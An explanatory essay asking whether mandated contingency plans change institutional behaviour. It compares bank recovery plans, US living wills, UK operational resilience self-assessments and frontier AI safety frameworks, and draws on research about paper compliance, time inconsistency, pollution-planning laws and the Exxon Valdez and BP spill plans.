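# Do mandated contingency plans change what institutions do? Bank living wills, operational resilience and frontier AI safety frameworks

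## Four kinds of plan, and who writes, reads and enforces them

A mandated contingency plan is a document that a law or regulator requires an institution to write, explaining how it would handle a severe event. Large banks have written such plans since the 2008 financial crisis. UK financial firms write a related document about computer failures, cyber attacks and other disruptions to service. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models have published similar policies, at first by choice and now in some places by law. Regulators read many of these documents, and some can punish an institution for a bad one. Whether writing a plan changes how an institution acts, in ordinary times or in a crisis, is still disputed.

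The documents come in four main kinds. A recovery plan is a bank's plan for restoring itself to health while its owners still control it. A resolution plan, or living will, covers the sale or orderly winding-up of a bank that has failed. An operational resilience self-assessment is a UK firm's written record of how it meets the rules on keeping its services running. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing its strongest models for severe risks and responding to what it finds.

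### How a bank fails, and what the authorities do

A bank owes its depositors money on demand, but it has lent most of that money out for years or put it into bonds. This works as long as few depositors want their cash at once. When many do, in a run, the bank must sell loans and bonds quickly, often at a loss, so a bank that was only short of cash may end up owing more than it owns. Depositors who withdraw early get all their money and latecomers may not, so it is sensible to withdraw on a rumour.

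Deposit insurance weakens that logic. In the US, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits up to a limit, which was $250,000 per depositor and bank during the failures of 2023. Anything above the limit is an uninsured deposit. A company that keeps its payroll in one account can have millions there, so it has a strong reason to withdraw its money before others do.

Ordinary bankruptcy works badly for a failed bank because a court freezes creditors' claims while it sorts them out, and depositors who need their wages and rent money cannot wait. Public authorities can instead handle the failed bank outside ordinary liquidation, a process called resolution. When an insured US bank fails, the FDIC takes charge of it as receiver and must by law choose the method that costs its insurance fund least.

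The FDIC usually hopes for a weekend sale. The authorities close the bank, typically on a Friday, the FDIC auctions it, and on Monday a healthy bank opens the branches with the deposits intact. Travis Hill (2025), the FDIC's head, called this generally the best outcome in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* and described the obstacles to it. Bidders have very little time to study the failed bank's loans, deposits and risks, so the bank needs to be able to fill a virtual data room, a secure online store of documents for buyers, very quickly. If the information is late or incomplete, bidders offer less to cover risks they cannot assess, and the insurance fund pays the difference. The FDIC has also had to speed up, replacing a computer model for comparing bids that often took staff days to run with one that takes hours.

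If no acceptable buyer turns up in time, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it runs to keep the branches and payments going until a sale. But customers keep leaving, and each departure lowers the sale price. Hill compared this to a melting ice cube. After the mortgage lender IndyMac failed in 2008, depositors took almost $3 billion out of its FDIC-run successor within two weeks. The receiver also needs a lot of cash immediately, because depositors can withdraw long before the loans are sold.

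For the very largest banks a weekend sale may be impossible, because few rivals could absorb one. The authorities' alternative is a bail-in, which turns the bank's debt into equity. For example, a bank might have assets of 100, funded by 85 of deposits, 10 of long-term bonds and 5 of shareholders' money. If it loses 7, the shareholders' 5 is gone and the bank is insolvent by 2. The authorities cancel 2 of the bonds and convert the other 8 into new shares. The bank now has assets of 93 against deposits of 85, its former bondholders own it, and neither depositors nor taxpayers have paid for the loss.

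This works only if the bank has issued enough such bonds beforehand, so regulators require the largest banks to keep a minimum amount outstanding. The bail-in must also hold up under the law of every country where the bondholders live. Hill recalled that staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission foresaw challenges under American securities law to a bail-in of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse in 2023. Some large US groups plan a variant called "single point of entry", in which only the parent company files for bankruptcy. Its shareholders and bondholders take the losses while its subsidiary banks keep operating.

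### Recovery plans and living wills

Living wills are a response to the financial crisis of September 2008, when Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank with some $700 billion of assets, collapsed. Lehman's officials had estimated that an orderly unwinding might take six months with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Suska 2017, *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime*). On 14 September they learned that no support would come, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the next morning.

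US law exempted Lehman's derivatives contracts from the usual freeze on creditors, so most of its trading partners rushed to end their contracts. The two sides then could not agree on who owed whom. In one case Lehman claimed $484 million from a firm that said Lehman owed it $217 million. Investors pulled more than $300 billion out of money market funds within the week. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG in a deeply unpopular rescue. Congress responded to the chaos and the bailouts with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires the largest financial groups to plan for their own failure.

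A recovery plan deals with an earlier stage, when the bank is in trouble but has not failed. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, reports each year on where each bank stands. According to its *Resolution report 2023* (2023), the bank is responsible for its own recovery plan, which lists the measures it would use to stabilise itself in a crisis and stay in business without government intervention. Typical measures are raising new capital and selling a division. FINMA must approve the plan and can attach conditions. Its approval means only that the plan as a whole meets the legal requirements, not that FINMA has confirmed the bank could carry it out.

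The US has two kinds of living will because a large banking group has two layers. The holding company at the top can file for bankruptcy like any other company, but the insured bank beneath it cannot. The FDIC resolves the bank under a separate law.

The Title I plan, named after a part of the Dodd-Frank Act, covers the whole group and assumes that the parent goes through bankruptcy. The rule behind it, *Resolution Plans* (2019) in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the code of US federal regulations, applies mainly to groups with $250 billion or more in assets, foreign ones included. The biggest US groups file every two years and the rest every three. The board of directors must approve the plan, though a foreign group's board may delegate the task. A full plan has to set out the following:

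- the steps the group would take if it failed, how long each would need, and how much capital and cash they would call for
- a map of which legal entity runs which business, and of the staff, computer systems and guarantees the entities share
- the major trading partners, and whether the failure of any one of them could bring the group down
- the obstacles to an orderly failure, with a timetable for removing them

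The group must allow for failure in a severe recession and may not count on extraordinary government support to prevent it from failing. Suska noted that the confidential versions reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages. The public sees a summary that includes the main businesses, the finances and an outline of the resolution strategy.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan together and normally reply within twelve months. They class weaknesses as shortcomings or deficiencies. A shortcoming raises questions about the plan's feasibility, and the group has until its next filing to address it. A deficiency could undermine the plan's feasibility, and the group must file a revised plan, normally within 90 days. If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies may impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the group's growth and activities. After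 two more years without an adequate plan, they may order it to sell assets or operations.

Both agencies have to agree before any of this happens. In September 2026 they declared no deficiency in any of 15 plans, but they doubted that American Express's plan was feasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*).

Under the rule, the plan does not bind a bankruptcy court, a receiver or any other authority that handles the group's failure.

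The insured depository institution (IDI) plan covers only the bank and is written for the FDIC, which would handle the bank's failure. According to the rule text reproduced in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Redline current regulation 360.10 and resolution planning rule text*, the plan is meant to enable the FDIC to give depositors timely access to their insured money, get the most for the bank's assets and limit creditors' losses. Under the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024), banks with $100 billion or more in assets write full plans, while those with $50 billion to $100 billion file information only.

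The FDIC has since retreated from much of that rule. In April 2025 it waived the requirement that banks build their plans around a bridge bank, and the standard for judging whether a plan was credible. In June 2026 it proposed to go further, as Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains. The rule would no longer cover banks with less than $100 billion in assets, and the rest would no longer have to devise a failure scenario or a resolution strategy. They would instead supply operating facts, such as a map of their computer systems and the daily cutoff time for payments.

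### Who holds the pen

Banks write both US plans. In the European Union, the resolution authority writes the resolution plan under the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the authority starts from the bank's recovery plan and adds operational and financial data that the bank supplies in a set format. The bank must also document the services its critical functions depend on and show how they could continue in resolution.

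Switzerland, outside the EU, splits the work in a similar way. FINMA writes the resolution plan. The bank writes the recovery plan and an emergency plan for keeping its Swiss deposit and payment services running if it is at risk of insolvency. FINMA judges whether the emergency plan is ready to implement.

The argument for having the authority write the plan is that the authority will be in charge when a bank fails. Hill argued in 2023 that the FDIC and the buyers would decide how a regional bank is sold, whatever the bank had written beforehand. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises US national banks, complained in January 2026 that the IDI rule seemed to be an attempt to "shift the FDIC's own statutory responsibilities to banks". Cleary Gottlieb reads the June 2026 proposal as a step towards the European model.

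The argument for the American model is that a bank that must write its own plan has to look for obstacles itself and have its board sign off on what it finds. A regulator working from data the bank sends may learn as much about the bank, but nobody inside the bank has had to think through its failure.

Who writes the plan also affects what a regulator can punish. US agencies can penalise a group for a plan they do not find credible. FINMA writes the plan itself, so it assesses the bank's preparations instead. Between 2016 and 2022 it gave the two largest Swiss banks rebates on their requirements for loss-absorbing capital as they became easier to resolve. Since January 2023 it has been able to add surcharges when it finds shortcomings.

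### Self-assessments of operational resilience

A bank can be solvent and still unable to make a payment. UK regulators opened a debate on this problem in 2018, the year a botched computer migration at TSB, a retail bank, locked customers out of their accounts. The rules that followed also cover insurers, investment exchanges and payment companies. Regulators assume that disruption will happen, so the rules focus on how quickly a firm recovers.

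*Operational resilience*, a 2026 page from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines an important business service as one whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the financial system or its markets. For each such service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it may allow, measured at least in time. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish mapping what each service relies on and testing whether they could stay within the tolerance during severe but plausible disruptions.

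The self-assessment records the results and is deliberately short. Firms do not usually include every piece of evidence, and the FCA accepts this so long as the board can understand the position and decide where to spend money. The board is the first reader, but the FCA also reviews self-assessments, raises weaknesses with the firms concerned, and publishes examples of good and poor practice without naming firms. There is no special penalty for a weak document, though the FCA can still use its ordinary powers to enforce its rules.

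### Frontier safety frameworks

No disaster on the scale of Lehman prompted the AI documents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

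The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says frontier AI safety frameworks deal with risks that ordinary risk management may not adequately address. The main ones are help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyber attacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. The Forum says the frameworks draw on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security.

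A framework is mainly a developer's promise to strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a named level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests its models against the threshold. When a model crosses it, the next question is whether the new safeguards are good enough for the company to release the model or train it further.

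The frameworks vary in how much they commit companies to do. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some provision for accountability, but this may be only an intention to involve the board or outside experts. OpenAI, for instance, has an internal group that approves its accounts of how a severe harm might come about. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework, and nobody outside the company can reject it. California's Senate Bill 53 has begun to change this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

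### The plans compared

A living will is a plan for limiting the damage after a bank has failed, while a safety framework is mostly meant to prevent harm.

| | Recovery plan | Title I plan (US) | IDI plan (US) | Resilience self-assessment (UK) | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The bank | The banking group | The insured bank | The firm, with its board's approval | The AI developer |
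| Event planned for | Severe stress, with the owners still in control | Failure of the whole group | Failure of the insured bank | Disruption of an important business service | A model with dangerous capabilities |
| Reviewer | The supervisor (in Switzerland, FINMA) | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC together | The FDIC | The board, then the regulators | Mostly the developer itself; outside experts in some cases |
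| Sanction | In Switzerland, no approval, or approval with conditions | Stricter capital, leverage or liquidity rules, limits on growth, finally forced sales | Enforcement action under the 2024 rule; the FDIC proposed in 2026 to drop the provision | The regulators' ordinary enforcement powers | None for a voluntary framework; legal penalties under some new statutes |
| Testing | In Switzerland, a check against the law, not of readiness | The Federal Reserve examines data systems; the group reports its own exercises | Capability tests under the 2024 rule; the FDIC proposed in 2026 to drop them | The firm's own tests against severe but plausible scenarios | Tests of the model, usually before release |
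| Publicity | In Switzerland, a yearly status report from FINMA | Public summary, confidential remainder | Public summary, confidential remainder; wholly confidential under the 2026 proposal | No duty to publish; the FCA issues general findings | Public |

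## What it means for a plan to change behaviour

Regulators require a plan because they want the institution, or the people who deal with it, to act differently as a result. A plan binds when it leads an institution to do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. In paper compliance, the institution produces the document but leaves its structure, capabilities and decisions as they were. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart for years, so it helps to know what evidence each would leave.

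### Four ways a plan could matter

A plan's most direct effect is on the institution's structure, before any crisis. While drawing up a living will, a bank may discover that its payments business depends on a computer system owned by a foreign subsidiary. It can then move the system, merge legal entities, sell a business that would be hard to wind up, or issue more of the long-term debt that a bail-in needs. Many of these changes appear in company registers and published accounts. A costly change suggests that the plan had an effect if it removes an obstacle named in the plan and has no better commercial explanation. Under paper compliance, the bank names the obstacle and sets a date for removing it, then postpones it in the next plan. Or it lists as an achievement a reorganisation that it was going to carry out anyway.

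Planning may also build capabilities, such as the ability to give bidders a complete file on a bank's loans within a day or to restore payments from a backup site. Financial accounts do not show whether an institution has these capabilities, so someone has to ask for a demonstration, preferably at short notice and under conditions that the institution did not choose. If the plan exists only on paper, staff have a written procedure and a list of phone numbers but have never carried out the procedure, or have rehearsed it only in an exercise designed to succeed.

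A third possibility is that the plan alters decisions in the crisis. The plan may set a trigger, a condition for acting that is fixed in advance. When it is met, managers might sell a division, or an AI developer might hold back a model, where they would otherwise have waited. Minutes and emails can show whether anyone opened the plan, but people may consult it and then do what they would have done anyway. It is better evidence if an institution takes a painful step early while similar institutions without a plan put it off. If the plan has no effect, managers improvise or agree among themselves that the trigger has not quite been met.

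Finally, a plan may change what investors and regulators know and expect, which can matter even when the institution itself does nothing. Creditors who believe the authorities will impose losses on them charge a bank more to borrow, which makes risk more expensive for the bank. The yield on its bonds should then move when regulators reject its plan. If investors still expect a rescue, yields do not change. A regulator who reads the plan may learn which foreign authority has to agree to a sale. Changed expectations can also do harm, since people who trust a reassuring document may accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

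### When firms act on the plans they write

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that regulators order planning when their usual tools work badly. A regulator can prescribe equipment, which suits an industry of similar firms, or it can limit the harm a firm may cause, which requires a way to measure that harm. Meat plants differ a great deal, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has shipped, so the regulator tells each plant to analyse its own hazards and write its own controls. They call this management-based regulation, and its advantage is that firms know their own processes better than any inspector does. The same reasoning applies to bank failures, because banks differ and nobody can measure how smoothly a bank would fail until it does.

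In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm decides whether to pay for planning before it knows what it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan. Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning uncovers a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan by choice if planning costs less than that. If planning costs more, the regulator has to require it. The regulator doesn't have to require the firm to carry out the plan, because a firm that finds a saving will take it. Massachusetts relied on this logic when it required factories to plan cuts in toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans.

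If there is also a 10% chance that planning uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it, the firm now expects to lose $100,000, even before it pays for the planning. It would prefer not to look, and if the law makes it look, it has a reason to do a poor job or to hide what it finds. A duty to carry out plans therefore undermines the planning it depends on. Coglianese and Lazer thought that most firms would lack sufficient reason to plan or to follow through. In those cases the regulator has to enforce both and be able to judge the analysis behind the plan.

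Most of the benefit of a good living will goes to depositors, creditors and the insurance fund, because a failed bank's owners generally lose their money however smoothly the authorities handle the failure. A bank that must remove every obstacle it names therefore has a motive to name few. This motive is weaker in operational resilience, because a firm whose payments stop also loses customers.

American food regulators found plans hard to check. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not finished analysing its hazards. Those 47 were less than 1% of all plants, so the true rate may have been different. The Food and Drug Administration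 inspected each fish processor only once a year. On about half of these visits the relevant production line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

### How a plan becomes a ceremony

The firm in Coglianese and Lazer's model knows what it is hiding, but an organisation's documents can also come to differ from its practice without anyone intending it, as the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) from its daily work. Organisations often adopt a policy because lawmakers, professions and the public regard it as the mark of a responsible organisation. Adopting it brings legitimacy and money, and protects against charges of negligence, whether or not it improves the work.

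But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore "decouple" their formal structure from the work itself. They keep the structure, let staff sort out the work among themselves, and make inspection a formality. Insiders and outsiders assume one another's good faith, which spares everybody embarrassment. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud, because staff who keep up appearances also commit themselves to making things work in practice.

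Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to evaluate. A car is much easier to evaluate than an education, and a plan for a disaster that may never happen is harder to evaluate than either. They also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice. This suggests that contingency plans are probably ceremonial if rival firms file very similar documents but perform very differently in exercises. Similar documents alone are weak evidence, because regulators prescribe the contents. Meyer and Rowan offered a theory, illustrated mainly with schools and hospitals, so applying it to banks requires separate evidence.

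In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, another sociologist, Lee Clarke (1989), compared an approved plan with the event it covered, an oil spill in Alaska. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef and lost about 260,000 barrels of crude oil. Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, had a 248-page contingency plan for those waters, and regulators had approved it. Clarke reported that perhaps two-thirds of the plan consisted of maps and equipment lists. Alyeska had included a spill of 200,000 barrels only because state regulators insisted. It gave the scenario two pages and called such a spill highly unlikely.

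| | Alyeska's scenario for 200,000 barrels | The spill in March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots, low seas | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles per hour by the third day |
| Equipment | Floating barriers and skimmers on site within five hours | Full emergency crew on site after at least 14 hours; barriers around the ship some 21 hours later |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | Available, with no estimate of the quantity or delay | 4,000 gallons on hand; nearly 500,000 needed |
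| Coordination | Flawless communication, every agency in its role | Confusion, with officials unwilling to decide on their own |

Alyeska had also assumed that it would recover half of the oil at sea. Some observers blamed the slow start, but Clarke doubted that any amount of equipment could have contained such a large slick. During BP's 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Clarke wrote in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that no response on open water had ever recovered even 20%. The Alaskan planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, almost unchanged, to a very large one.

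Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations use such plans, which he called "fantasy documents", as symbols of control. The US Postal Service, for example, planned how to deliver mail after a nuclear war. According to Guillén's (2001) review of the book, members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters.

Guillén also found Clarke's argument inconsistent. Some passages treat fantasy documents as having no effect on how organisations work, while others treat them as dangerous because people who believe in a plan become less vigilant. Guillén suspected that the second view was right, in which case a bad plan can be worse than none. Clarke and Perrow, who studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, observed that organisations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems, to themselves as well as to others. But Clarke also described disasters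 that realistic planning had made less severe. The Alaskan plan failed in ways a careful reader could have foreseen by questioning its assumptions about the weather or comparing the stock of chemicals with the size of the spill.

### Promises made in calm

An institution can write a realistic plan, fully intend to follow it, and still abandon it. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using the example of a flood plain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building houses there is worth 10 to the owners, that a flood would cost 50, and that levees to prevent it would cost the government 30. The best policy is to announce that there will be no levees, so that nobody builds. But once the houses are standing, it makes sense to spend 30 to save 50. Builders foresee this and build anyway, and society pays 30 for something worth 10. A policy is time-inconsistent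 if it is best when announced but no longer best when it has to be carried out.

In Kydland and Prescott's model, a later policy affects welfare both directly and through what people did earlier because they expected it. When the time comes to set that policy, those earlier decisions have already been made, so a policymaker who chooses the best available option ignores the policy's effect on them. That choice matches the best original plan only if expectations had no influence on the earlier decisions, or if that influence made no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott argued that the problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices shape earlier decisions, not because policymakers are short-sighted.

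A government's promise to let a big bank's creditors take losses has the same structure. It makes creditors careful while they believe it, but in a panic the government may prefer a rescue to the risk of a wider collapse. In 2023 the Swiss authorities chose a hurried takeover of Credit Suisse over the resolution they had prepared. An AI developer that promises to stop work on a dangerous model is in a similar position. It gains trust when it makes the promise, but keeping it later means giving up that work, perhaps while its rivals continue.

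Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to limit discretion with rules, which can be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) distinguishes a rule that prescribes the same action in all circumstances, such as never giving flood relief, from one that sets different responses in advance for different circumstances. A trigger in a contingency plan is a rule of the second kind. It helps only if breaking it would leave the decision-maker worse off than keeping it, so who can waive it matters a great deal.

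Structural change is another solution. If the owners in the flood plain had to build on stilts, so that a flood cost only 20, the government would no longer want to spend 30 on levees, and people would believe its promise not to build them. A living will could work like this for a bank by making it easier to wind up, which would make a bailout less tempting.

### If planning matters more than plans

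People who defend contingency plans against examples like Alaska's can quote President Dwight Eisenhower. According to the Eisenhower Library, he repeated an Army saying at a defence conference in November 1957: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." In lines that Shtar reproduces in *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*, Eisenhower explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the first thing to do is throw the plans out of the window, but that people who have not been planning cannot start work intelligently.

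That is a good argument for planning by choice, but it justifies a legal mandate only if the people who do the planning are also the people who act in the crisis. If a bank pays consultants to write its living will, the consultants learn the most from it. And since the FDIC takes charge when an insured bank fails, FDIC staff may need the practice more than the bank's managers do.

What the planners learn would also have to be useful in a crisis unlike the one they imagined. Knowing where the deposit records are would probably help, but knowing the steps of a bankruptcy that never takes place might not.

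A requirement to plan can change behaviour by itself only if firms plan too little when left alone but act on what they learn without further pressure. Massachusetts counted on this with its factories. Planning is not enough when acting on the lessons costs the firm money, as removing obstacles to its own orderly failure usually does.

The most doubtful condition is that firms learn as much from compulsory planning as from voluntary planning. Firms will tend to put their effort into the document, because regulators can read it but cannot observe the thinking behind it. Where a firm's own interests would lead it to carry out a good plan, Coglianese and Lazer suggested that regulators could partly address this by checking whether the firm hired people with the right training and studied the causes of its hazards.

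The saying also undervalues plans. If a bank has issued bonds to absorb losses because its plan called for them, the bonds are there in any crisis, even if nobody opens the plan. Eisenhower's advice also conflicts with Kydland and Prescott's, because a mandate that lets decision-makers abandon a plan when events surprise everyone will usually also let them abandon it when keeping a promise becomes painful.

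### Why the evidence is thin

Research on required planning has lagged behind its use, and Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, noted that few empirical studies existed. In banking, one reason is that full US living wills are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the banks later did. The banks and their regulators can, but both have a stake in the answer. Official reviews after a disaster are not neutral evidence either. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argued that authorities often produce such reports to prove they have done something.

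Regulators also tend to introduce rules together. After 2008, the banks that had to write living wills also had to hold more capital and pass stress tests, so any of these requirements may explain why a bank is safer. Coglianese and Lazer reported that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but US regulators introduced the first of that decade's planning rules for chemical accidents in 1992, halfway through the period. Coglianese and Lazer warned that their before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

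Better-run firms probably write better plans. If banks with good plans survive crises more often, the plans may have helped, or competent managers may account for both the plans and the survival. Researchers could compare banks just above and just below the size at which a planning rule applies, but regulators often apply several rules at the same size, which makes the effect of the planning rule hard to isolate.

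Even with all of this solved, crises are too rare. Suppose that researchers had two groups of crises that were alike except that the institutions in one group had plans. Half of the crises without plans end badly, and plans cut that share to 30%, which would be a large effect. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist (its significance level). The number of crises needed in each group, n, follows in four steps:

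1. If plans made no difference, both groups would share the average rate of 40%. The gap between them would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n), or 0.693/√n.
2. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard deviations, in either direction, 5% of the time. The study therefore counts a gap as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.693/√n, or 1.358/√n.
3. With true rates of 50% and 30%, the observed gap varies around 0.20 with a standard deviation of √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ n), or 0.678/√n. To pass the cutoff 80% of the time, the true gap must exceed it by 0.842 of these standard deviations, or 0.571/√n.
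4. So 0.20 = (1.358 + 0.571)/√n. This gives √n = 9.645 and n ≈ 93.

The study needs about 93 crises with plans and 93 without, and large banks with living wills have had far fewer. With ten crises in each group, a gap would have to exceed 43 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study would miss the real 20-point effect about six times in seven. If plans cut the share of bad endings only from 50% to 40%, the study would need nearly 390 crises in each group. Bank failures also come in clusters, and several failures in the same panic provide less evidence than the same number of separate failures.

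Changes in structure and capabilities are easier to study than behaviour in a crisis, because each filing or exercise adds an observation. But a bank that performs well in an exercise may still perform badly in a run.

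## Planning mandates whose results can be counted

Large bank failures are too rare for statistical analysis, but other planning laws cover outcomes that are easier to count. Thousands of factories must report the amounts of toxic chemicals they release each year, and accidents at chemical plants are common enough to study statistically. Large oil spills and pandemics are rarer, but detailed records of the 2010 spill and the 2020 pandemic show what planners had expected and what happened.

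### Pollution plans in fourteen states

In the 1990s, fourteen US states required manufacturers to plan how they would prevent toxic pollution and to file public reports on their progress. These laws were management-based regulation, like the rules for meat plants. Most states passed no such law, so researchers could compare the regulated firms with a large group of similar firms the laws did not cover, which is rarely possible in banking.

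Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the quantities of listed chemicals that larger plants release each year. She compared how much releases changed at plants with a planning duty and at plants without one. If, to use invented numbers, average releases fell from 200,000 to 120,000 pounds in states with planning laws and from 200,000 to 150,000 pounds elsewhere, the laws would get credit only for the extra 30,000 pounds. The comparison removes the effect of anything that lowered releases equally in both groups, such as cheaper clean technology or a new federal rule.

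Plants required to plan cut their releases by 30% more than other plants, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the project that funded the work. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, puts the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. The plants required to plan were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

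States that pass such laws may have greener voters, or firms that were already cleaning up. Bennear controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, and plant and firm characteristics, but could not control for differences she couldn't measure.

The plants also report the figures themselves, and a plant reports a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. In an example from Stavins and Miller, a plant releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first, but its use of the second falls just below the threshold, so it stops reporting the second. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, although the true total could be as high as 995. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) estimated that this effect might account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

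That does not invalidate the 30% result. Thresholds apply in every state, so they distort the comparison only if plants with a planning duty dropped below them more often than plants elsewhere. Those plants did have an extra reason to, since they would avoid the state's rules as well. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from plants avoiding the law, though even they had to use less of the chemical to do so.

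The study also cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of publicity, a limitation that matters more for banks. The states required public progress reports along with the plans, and Stavins and Miller thought the reports helped by letting people compare plants. Most of a US living will is confidential, so a bank regulator who copies only the planning requirement from these laws might get a smaller effect.

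Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, examined a wider set of 38 state programmes, many of which offered plants advice or grants instead of requiring them to plan. Among some 7,100 plants followed from 1988 to 2003, average releases were 39% lower after a state adopted a programme, but when Bui allowed for other influences, she attributed a fall of about 12% to the programmes. The effect was 24% in states that adopted programmes early and 5% in those that adopted them late. She also found strong signs that plants learned from programmes in other states.

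Free technical advice worked best in Bui's data. Penalties for failing to report did little, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor. She attributed this to regulators' inability to check what plants told them. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, which she thought might reflect a change in reporting rather than in pollution.

The effect of a planning duty may also fade. A plant can find each overlooked saving only once, so after the first few rounds of planning the remaining measures are likely to cost it money.

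Voluntary schemes did worse. Coglianese and Nash describe a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran with the metal-finishing industry from 1998. The roughly 300 firms that joined had made real improvements since 1992, but many came before the programme began. A clean-up of the Charles River in Boston did improve the water, but researchers gave much of the credit to enforcement actions that accompanied the agency's goals.

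### Plans to prevent chemical accidents

Accidents resemble the events that banks plan for more closely than routine pollution does. Under the EPA's Risk Management Program, plants that hold more than a set quantity of toxic or flammable chemicals must assess their hazards, write procedures to prevent accidents and file a five-year accident history.

Coglianese and Nash report that Paul Kleindorfer, a management scholar, analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 plants. If those accidents fell within a single five-year filing period, the average plant had one about every 38 years. A plant manager could therefore spend a whole career without an accident that tested the plan. But the regulator can look for patterns across the industry, and Kleindorfer found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all affected accident rates.

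The programme's effect is hard to isolate because it began nationwide, leaving no group of states for comparison. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* uses data from 1994 to 2000, although the first plans were due only in 1999, and describes its assessment as preliminary. The EPA, assessing its own rule in the *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for a 2024 revision, judged the programme effective but tightened it because major accidents kept happening.

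A National Academies committee concluded in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that rules against rare disasters are inherently difficult to evaluate, and that claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation too often rested on anecdotes.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress required oil companies to plan for the worst spill they could cause. On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that then oversaw offshore drilling, had approved BP's plan the year before.

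BP's regional plan ran to 582 pages. It listed walruses and sea otters among the Gulf's sensitive species and named as a wildlife expert Peter Lutz, a professor who had died in 2005. It also gave wrong telephone numbers for several marine scientists, according to *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* in The Christian Science Monitor. More seriously, the plan had nothing on how to deal with a blowout in deep water, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* by the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility.

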